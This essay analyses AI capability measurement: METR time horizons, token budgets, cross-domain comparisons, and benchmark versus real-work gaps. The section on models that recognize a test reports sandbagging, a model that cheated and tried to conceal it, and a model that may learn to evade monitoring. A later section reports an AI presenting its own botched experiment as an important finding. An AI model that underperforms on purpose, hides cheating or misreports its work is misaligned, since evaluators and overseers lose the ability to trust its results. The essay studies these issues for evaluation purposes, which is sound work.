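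AISI and METR probably got different results because METR's lower limit was already more than three times AISI's, and because Opus 4.5 was an older model, with a horizon of about five hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually achieve more with large budgets. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones.

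The rules for submitting answers also differed. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and could try again if it had not. The benefit of a larger budget therefore came partly from having more attempts, with a reliable signal of when to stop. Few software projects provide such a signal. Where agents can't check their work, more tokens may not help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

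The token budget affects how fast the measured horizon grows as well as its level. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The same increase in slope would shorten AISI's earlier doubling time for cyber tasks from 4.7 months to about 2.9. An evaluator who keeps the same token limit for years may therefore report steady growth while the horizon a well-funded user could reach grows faster.

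### What longer tasks cost to run

METR found that the budget hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, but this is unlikely to hold for the week-long tasks in TH2. AISI estimates that agents need millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for week-long work. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens in this test on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

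Six runs of a single task at 1 billion tokens each would use 6 billion tokens. With the token limit used for Opus 4.5, METR's whole evaluation of a model on TH1.1, about 1,000 runs, could use at most 8 billion. Longer tasks are therefore expensive to run, in addition to the expense of timing people on them. Evaluators will be tempted to keep the token limit low on these tasks, where a low limit distorts the measured horizon most.

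McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, because results at high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, while results at low budgets indicate what almost anyone could do. High budgets matter more for early warning, since the first groups to use AI for month-long research projects will probably be rich. A sensible minimum budget is the cost of paying a person to do the same task, which at $50 an hour is $2,000 for a 40-hour task.

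### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. It might cheat less than it would in real use, or hold back and fail tasks it could do. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A developer could also train a model to hold back.

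Evaluators look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results were misleading. Both checks depend on the developer to give evaluators access to the reasoning and answer the questions truthfully. The review also works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

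METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credited OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, because such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It said a test before release can't rule this out, and that ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

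Without that access, a failure shows only that the agent did not do the task with the tools, budget and instructions it had, whereas an honest pass shows that it can do the task. So if reviewers have caught the cheating, a horizon is better evidence that a model has reached some level than that it remains below it.

If all models held back to the same degree, the measured doubling time would not change, just as a constant error in the human times would not change it. If every model's measured horizon were half its true horizon, for example, each milestone would only appear to arrive one doubling time late. If newer models held back more than older ones, measured growth would be too slow, and the delay would lengthen as models improved.

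## Whether horizons grow together across kinds of work

METR computes its horizons almost entirely from software tasks. They can represent general capability only if a single underlying ability drives results in many fields, so that a good test in any of them measures it, or if different fields depend on different abilities but progress elsewhere follows progress in software after a fairly steady delay.

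In the AXRP interview, David Rein of METR gave a reason to expect progress in other kinds of work to come later than in software. Developers have concentrated on software, and Rein accepted the objection that software results therefore overstate what AI can do elsewhere. But if the methods that improved software skills are general, applying them to other work may mostly take commercial effort.

The length of the delay depends on how far apart the fields are and how fast they grow. If horizons in two fields have the same doubling time d, and one is r times as long as the other, the delay is

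d · log₂ r

If time horizons in both fields double every 4 months and the horizon in software is 50 times longer, the weaker field stays about 23 months behind. Progress in software would then provide almost two years' warning of similar progress in the weaker field.

If the doubling times differ, the delay between fields keeps growing. Suppose two fields both have a horizon of 1 hour today, but one doubles every 4 months and the other every 20. The slower field reaches a working week about 7 years after the faster one, and a working month almost 10 years after it. A long horizon in the fast field would be weak evidence of when the slow one will reach the same length.

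### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) was the first broad attempt to test which of these cases is closer to the truth. It covers nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use and driving. METR mostly reused published scores and combined them with estimates of how long the tasks take people.

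Many leaderboards give only an overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to work out both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR used the average slope from its own software tasks, then found the horizon at which the curve predicted the model's actual score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave estimates within 25% of those from the normal method. For driving, METR took the average distance that Tesla's software drives before a person takes over, converted it to time, and multiplied by ln 2 to get the length of drive with a 50% chance of no intervention.

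Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had similar horizons, roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. This lag is close to the formula's result for a steady delay.

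Driving was an exception, with Tesla's horizon doubling only about every 20 months. But METR noted that Waymo, which doesn't publish comparable data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The human times behind these results are much rougher than those for METR's own tasks. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. The times for competitive programming problems came from a rule of thumb of 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. Errors in these times affect the exact doubling times more than the big differences between fields.

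The selection of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and designers may prefer fields where they expect progress soon. Computer use was the only field in the study with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such fields normally catch up or stagnate. The benchmarks also barely test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The study is good evidence that software was typical of the intellectual tasks that people had already turned into tests, but weak evidence about other tasks.

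### Where length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if AI models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the task length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

Video understanding failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would stay above 50% for videos up to about 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that the questions need about the same number of steps however long the video is. People with a video player can also skip to the relevant part, so a video's length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer.

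Price also did not predict success well on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive tasks. METR found this surprising because the skills involved seem similar to those its own tasks require.

The largest newer study suggests that much office work resembles the video questions in this respect. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to 6,648 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks. The raters had experience of the work. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers across 41 models did.

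Mertens and colleagues found that task length made little difference to success. In their data, a tenfold increase in length lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%, compared with about 34% in METR's data by the same method. In roughly half of the 22 job families Mertens and colleagues studied, length had no statistically significant relation to success. Doubling the length of one of their tasks divides the odds of success by only about 1.08, so METR's rule would exclude these tasks.

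Errors in the reported task lengths could flatten the relation, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference. The test format may also explain some of the difference. The models got all the necessary information in the prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words. A task may take a person a week because gathering the information takes days, and a model that starts with the information avoids most of that work.

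### A short doubling time with slow progress

Mertens and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of only 2.7 months for these tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at software. When success hardly depends on task length, a very small improvement greatly increases the length at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. They therefore prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate.

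The two can be compared by converting doubling times into odds. If d is the doubling time in months, and b is the drop in the logarithm of the odds when a task becomes ten times as long, the yearly gain in the logarithm of the odds is

(12/d) · 0.30 · b

where 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For office tasks, d is 2.7 and b is 0.27, which gives 0.36. For METR's tasks, with a d of 4.3 and a b of 1.08, the gain is about 0.9. A year of progress therefore raises a 50% success rate to about 59% on the office tasks and 71% on METR's. Progress on the office tasks was slower, despite the shorter doubling time.

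Doubling times from different fields are comparable only if the slopes are similar. The same doubt applies to METR's computer-use results, because METR had to assume a slope for benchmarks with only overall scores.

The office data still contain evidence that abilities grow together. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were broadly similar across job families, with a few exceptions. Counting only the parts of each job that a text model could help with, success rates ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, which is a fairly narrow range for such different work. A common ability could therefore exist even where horizons are useless for measuring it. Nguyen and Fithian likewise note that a single scale of difficulty can be useful even if human time predicts little.

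Growth may also depend on whether models can reason in writing. In a June 2026 study, models had to answer without written reasoning, on tasks from a broader set of fields than METR's. Their horizons doubled every 373 days, about a third of the pace on METR's software tasks. If the broader fields caused the difference, horizons have been growing faster in software than in other fields. If the lack of written reasoning caused it, recent growth came largely from models working through problems at length, and fields where that helps less may not see the same growth. We can't tell from this one figure which explanation is right.

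### The case for one common ability

The best evidence for a common ability is that different benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 80% of the time when they are in the same category and about 75% of the time when they are not. A benchmark therefore predicts how models rank in other categories almost as well as it predicts how they rank in its own.

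Much of this agreement may reflect the passage of time. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are closely correlated because both grow with age, and models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI says this partly explains some of the high correlations, and names METR's horizons and the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as an example where current models do differ. Correlation over time is still useful for early warning because it means the fields have improved during the same years. But it doesn't guarantee that they will continue to, since progress in one field could stop if developers stopped working on it.

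Comparing models released close together removes most of the effect of time, and the gains then look less even across kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 69% on business workflows, up from Sol's 60%. On long knowledge-work projects, Astra did better than Sol on analytical quality but worse on presentation, where Sol still led all models. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, but its accuracy was only modestly higher.

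The Epoch Capabilities Index can't settle whether horizons grow together across kinds of work, because Epoch AI designed it to capture a single factor. It would give each model one score even if the results depended on several separate abilities. Its benchmarks also leave out much work, because they include only tasks that someone has found a practical way to score. Some of what looks like general ability may therefore be ability at tasks that are easy to score.

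### Converting the ECI into horizons

The ECI and METR's horizons have nevertheless moved together closely enough for people to convert one into the other. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that ratio holds, a gain of ΔE points multiplies the horizon by

2^(ΔE/5)

At 5 points per doubling, a model that scores 20 points more than another would have a horizon 16 times as long. This estimate is sensitive to the number of points per doubling, because the error compounds. The horizon would be 32 times as long at 4 points per doubling, and about 10 times as long at 6.

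This conversion is tempting when METR has no measurement. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, uses it for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had begun to publish its own version of the index, which adds results from internal benchmarks. It published this version only as a chart, so the consultant had to read the values off it.

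A converted horizon is a reasonable guess about a new model, but it adds no independent evidence that the horizon trend has continued. The conversion assumes that the old relation between the two measures still holds, which a new measurement would test. It can also overstate horizons on real work, because benchmark tasks are easier. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal research work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

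Growth in software horizons is not isolated, since the ECI, which draws on a much wider collection of tests, has followed a similar course. But software has not clearly moved first. If the two measures rise at the same time, the horizon measures present ability on benchmarks, and any early warning has to come from extending the trend.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Mathematics has since provided a hard test of what a software horizon covers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Also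 on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, which put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

A time horizon of a working week gives no reason to expect a solution to a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. One reason is that METR designed the measure to leave out this kind of difficulty. Rein explained in the AXRP interview that most benchmarks look for questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. Models that solve olympiad problems count as geniuses by that standard, yet in 2025 they still had trouble with chores slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to measure what the models were missing, so it tried to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires.

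The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that timing only people who succeed makes multiplying two 2-digit numbers by hand look as hard as solving a simple differential equation. Both take about a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation.

METR's 2025 comparison of fields partly corrects for this in some benchmarks, including two sets of mathematics problems. It counts the expected time spent if people try one after another until somebody succeeds, which is roughly

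t/s

where t is the time for one attempt and s is the share of people who succeed. For an American contest with 15 questions in 3 hours, METR's assumptions imply that the last question takes about 24 minutes. But METR assumed that only 10% of people at its chosen level of skill would solve it, so it counts as a task of about 4 hours. For the best contestants it would be much shorter. For the Riemann hypothesis, s was zero, and the formula gives no finite length for anyone.

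A horizon specific to mathematics would not have helped much either. In 2025 METR found a doubling time of about 3 months for a test modelled on that contest. Mathematics horizons were 50 to 200 minutes in July 2025, and at that rate they would have reached about one to three working weeks by November 2026. That is somewhat longer than the software figure but still far short of the time a famous open problem takes.

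The proof does not contradict the software horizon, though, because average performance is a poor guide to the best result. On METR's curve, the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and the average slope for METR's 2025 tasks, an agent has about a 3% chance on a task that takes a working year. If the curve is as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance is about 9%. For a task that takes 50 working years, the chances are about 0.1% and just under 1%, respectively. These figures extrapolate far beyond any task METR has timed, so they are only illustrative. But an agent that fails 99% of enormous tasks can still produce remarkable results if people give it hundreds of different problems and a program rejects every wrong answer. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof checker can identify the rare success.

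Claude also had help from Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). METR's tasks measure what an agent does alone. An expert who chooses the problem and corrects the direction can get much more from the same model, and a time horizon doesn't measure how much more.

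Mathematics benchmarks gave a better hint that AI was advancing quickly in mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped solve long-standing open problems. It makes sense to watch tests from a field to detect a breakthrough in that field.

Solving a famous problem doesn't prove that a system is generally capable. METR's comparison of fields cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines, which can only play chess, plausibly have horizons of years. Claude is far more general than a chess engine, so its success in mathematics is more informative. But METR's update from the same day found that models still do poorly at designing AI evaluations, which people do routinely.

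## Whether test results carry over to messy work and judgment

Designing an evaluation is hard for AI partly because no program can score the result. METR's time horizons leave out nearly all work that a program can't score, including much of what software engineers do every day. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged in March 2025 that the models they had measured could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

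Messiness refers to features of real work that tests usually lack, such as unclear goals, missing context and slow feedback. A program can score a task only if someone has decided in advance what counts as success, and in many jobs that decision is the hard part. The program checks only what its author thought to test, so it may pass code that works but that no colleague would want to maintain. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of automatic score, so developers may be improving models most at the work that benchmarks measure. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compares automatic with human grading, raises this concern.

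For an early warning, the size of the gap between tests and real work matters less than whether it changes. As with the gaps between fields, a constant gap means AI will be able to do real work a fixed time after it can do the tests, but if the gap widens, the test trend is a poor guide to when that will happen.

### Messiness ratings

In 2025 METR rated how messy its tasks were. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that the tasks, besides being scored automatically, consistently differ from real work in several ways. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to economize on a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Its surroundings usually change only when it acts on them. METR drew up 16 factors from differences like these and used them to score every task that takes a person a minute or more.

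No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Witkin published by Transformer, argues that METR should have made this its main result, since the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. Even those tasks are tidy compared with ordinary work, because a program could score all of them.

But Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. So METR's first evidence pointed to a large gap in success rates between the two that was not growing. That evidence covered only the range of messiness in one task suite and models up to early 2025.

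### Human and automatic grading

METR next compared grading by automated tests with grading by people. In August 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, but it passed all of them in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without further work.

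Four of the 15 passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. One had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the average task took a maintainer.

The 38% pass rate is close to what METR's curve predicts for a model with a horizon of about an hour. Making the code work was therefore no harder in the real tasks than in METR's own, and nearly all of the gap came from the other things that maintainers care about.

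The sample is too small to show how large the gap was. With no successes in 15 attempts, the true share of acceptable changes could still have been as high as 18%. David Rein of METR advised readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. Both projects also have unusually high standards that much software doesn't need to meet, and METR had made little effort to adapt the agent to them.

In 2026 METR found a smaller gap when it asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, which is still enough to change a time horizon drastically. If reviewers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, fewer than half of the agent's attempts would be acceptable at any length, so it would have no 50% horizon. In practice reviewers probably reject a smaller share of very short changes, which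 leave less room for poor style or missing documentation.

### The developer trial

The 18 tasks came from a randomized trial that METR ran earlier in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. They took 19% longer with the tools, a figure repeated in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

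The best models at that time had horizons of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks took about that long. METR suggested that developers were slowed partly by having to fix code that worked but wasn't acceptable. Repairs can't explain the whole slowdown, though, because METR estimated that an average agent-written change would take 42 minutes to fix, well below 1.3 hours, even counting changes that failed the tests. Developers in the trial also had to write instructions, wait for the model and read its output.

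The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are far better and people use them differently. METR tried to repeat the study but reported in February 2026 that developers were keeping some tasks out of it because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the tools look less useful than they are. Many developers were also running agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR began to look for other methods, such as automatic analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

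The trial still gives reason to doubt self-reports. Developers misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so a company's impression that AI is speeding up its staff is weak evidence without measurements.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR began to test judgment directly in 2026. In June, it saw Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in hard software tasks. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents as much weaker where they need strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. The report drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, including breaking into METR's own computer systems and working out how to imitate sunlight.

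The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two kinds of judgment task, according to Newsroom America's account of MIT Technology Review's report. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and never found them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models had nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design can clear METR's bar even if its researchers would not use it. A count of useful designs alone would have been zero in both years and would not have shown the improvement.

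The philosophy task is probably based on a collection that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built the collection in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to study questions that people can make progress on by arguing, even though there is no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. For example, nobody can mark a model right or wrong on whether utilitarianism is true, but experts can agree much more often on whether a particular objection to it is good.

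The collection contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, such as whether it attacks a central point, how successful the attack is and whether its claims are correct. They then gave it an overall score. A model has to reproduce these scores.

One of the texts presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly places the "ought" in the first premise, which only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 accepted the objection and gave it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.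 Another critique places the "ought" in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

The main measure compares the order in which the model and the expert rank critiques of the same text. For each text, the error is

(sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order)/(number of pairs)

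where xᵢ and xⱼ are the expert's overall scores for the two critiques. Suppose an expert scores three critiques at 1, 0.35 and 0, and the model ranks the third above the second. The error is 0.35/3, or about 0.12. Confusing a good critique with a terrible one costs more than confusing two that are nearly equal.

The experts' ratings are the only answer key, so human performance on this task can only mean how well one expert agrees with another. One person, Emery Cooper, rated almost every critique, so the target partly reflects her taste. Still, the raters often agree closely. For example, four of them gave overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 to a critique of approval voting, in which voters may choose any number of candidates.

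A low score on this test is more informative than a high one. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well by recognizing writing style, because the long critiques they wrote are nearly always strong and those written by AI are disproportionately weak. If models did worse than people despite these clues, their judgment was probably poor.

In the 2025 experiments, more capable models judged arguments better, as one would expect if judgment improved along with other abilities. But letting a model reason at length before it answered usually did not improve its judgment. The rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 came with models that reason at length, so the ability to judge arguments may have accelerated much less.

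### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The models had to find the context and use the tools the work requires, and graders checked the output against a list of standards a human employee has to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

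In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or returned every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

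In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its code evidently ran, so a program that checked only for completed output would have missed the mistake. Catching it required someone to ask whether the result made sense.

Newer models still show a gap between test scores and real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

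A model that scores 65% may not be able to do 65% of the job, because the standards it misses may be the hard ones. A model that has failed every task may still be close to succeeding. Suppose a task has ten standards and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% it meets all ten about 1% of the time, at 90% about 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60% of the time. Models can therefore improve steadily on individual standards for years while finishing almost no tasks, and then start finishing many at once. The share of standards met is a more useful early warning than the number of acceptable tasks, which may hardly rise until the change is under way.

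Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove every task that AI learns to do, models will fail the remaining ones however capable they become. Evaluators can only measure a trend if they keep tasks after AI learns to do them.

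### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The largest estimate of the gap comes from Naam, who compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside the companies. The benchmark figures are ECI scores converted into METR horizons. All of these ratios are for 80% time horizons:

| Benchmark or forecast figure | Compared with OpenAI's horizon | Compared with Google's horizon |
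|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| ECI conversion, best models as of 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The figure for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's other statements are consistent with a figure of this size. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff give agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete 46% of them. If that figure and the 12 minutes describe the same agents, fitting METR's curve to both points gives a slope β of 0.58 and a 50% horizon of about 2.1 hours. METR's own fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same slope.

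In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did not claim that the intern usually succeeds at such tasks, so the announcement does not necessarily contradict a horizon of two hours or even 12 minutes. On the curve above, an agent would complete about one in five tasks that take three eight-hour days. OpenAI also said the agents work under human direction, with people setting priorities and judging which results to pursue.

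Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious. It concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and research as a whole has not sped up significantly. Naam took Google's time horizon from a separate document, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam's source is the same report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). People disagree about what this gap in performance means, and a ratio of 33 is hard to interpret because the two horizons measure different things.

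The most important difference is probably that METR times skilled people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's figure refers to the time its own researchers would need. METR found that newcomers to its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. At that ratio, 12 minutes for an insider is 1 to 3.6 hours for a newcomer, and a 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The ratio comes from a handful of tasks, but newcomers must be slower by a factor of this kind wherever staff know their work well.

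Some of the tasks that employees give to agents may also be impossible, because the idea behind them is wrong or essential information is missing. Naam lists this among the objections to the comparison. Suppose nobody could complete a share v of the tasks at any length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed on

0.8/(1 − v)

of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, a small number of impossible tasks has a large effect:

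| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon falls by a factor of | 80% horizon falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 15% | 1.8 | 10 |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent, however good, has an 80% horizon. The comparison would be sounder at a 50% success rate, where impossible tasks matter much less. METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, some 19 times the 2.1 hours calculated above for OpenAI's agents.

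The benchmark horizon in Naam's ratio is also uncertain because it was converted from ECI rather than measured. The ratio also depends heavily on which models are compared. For OpenAI, using the best models instead of the matching ones raises it from 33 to 133.

Together, these differences could account for most of the 33-fold gap, but the benchmark figure still isn't the right one for every purpose. A company that wants to replace its own researchers with agents has to compare the agents with people who know the work. For that comparison, 12 minutes and two hours are better guides than a working week.

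### The case against the graph

Witkin goes further than Naam and argues that METR's graph supports no meaningful conclusions. Besides the artificial tasks, he mainly criticizes the human timings. METR recruited its contractors mostly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on a task earned one. The successful timings average only about three per task. Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper carried some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training.

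The usual reply is that a uniform error in the timings would not change the growth rate. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip reports that one of the graph's authors has explained why he thinks its central findings still hold despite the criticism. Witkin answers that the errors need not be uniform. An expert might finish a long task many times faster than METR's contractors, but a very short one only slightly faster. Better timings would then reduce the estimated lengths of long tasks most, and growth would be slower than METR reports.

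By a rough calculation, growth would be slower but still very fast if the times recorded for long tasks were ten times too high. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 7.5 doublings in 27 months, or one every 3.6 months. If the 4 minutes is correct but experts would need only a tenth of the time recorded for 12-hour tasks, the horizon would have reached 1.2 hours instead. That is about 4.2 doublings, or one every 6.5 months.

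But some of Witkin's evidence also suggests that growth is faster than METR reports. METR watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that time would reduce the time estimates for short tasks most, which would increase the measured growth rate.

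Witkin is right that METR's published confidence intervals don't include errors in the human times, but allowing for such errors has changed the trend little. Training on public tasks could still have raised some scores, though most horizons barely changed when METR left those tasks out. The essay argues well against reading a horizon as the time that people in general would need, or as a measure of how much of an engineer's job AI can do, but its case against rapid growth on the tasks METR uses is much weaker.

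### A constant gap or a widening one

If a model's time horizon on tests stays 33 times as long as its horizon on real work, and test horizons double every 3.6 months, then the horizon on real work is about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. Forecasters could then estimate when models will reach a given horizon on real work by adding 18 months to the date from the test trend.

If r is growing, real work improves more slowly than test results. When test horizons double every d months and r doubles every D months, the doubling time on real work is

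1/(1/d − 1/D)

If horizons on tests double every 3.6 months, and the ratio of test horizons to real-work horizons doubles every 6 months, then horizons on real work double only every 9 months. If that ratio also doubles every 3.6 months, horizons on real work don't grow at all, even though test horizons keep growing at the same rate.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period for such a claim. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold. That would raise the success rate on tasks at the old 80% horizon from 80% to only about 86%. If staff also began giving agents slightly harder tasks of the same length, the success rate could have stayed flat. People tend to give an agent harder work as they come to trust it,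 and OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks.

Other evidence for a widening gap is indirect. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not have extended to tasks that are hard to check automatically. In September, METR limited its favourable judgment of Claude Mythos 5.2 to verifiable tasks, and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

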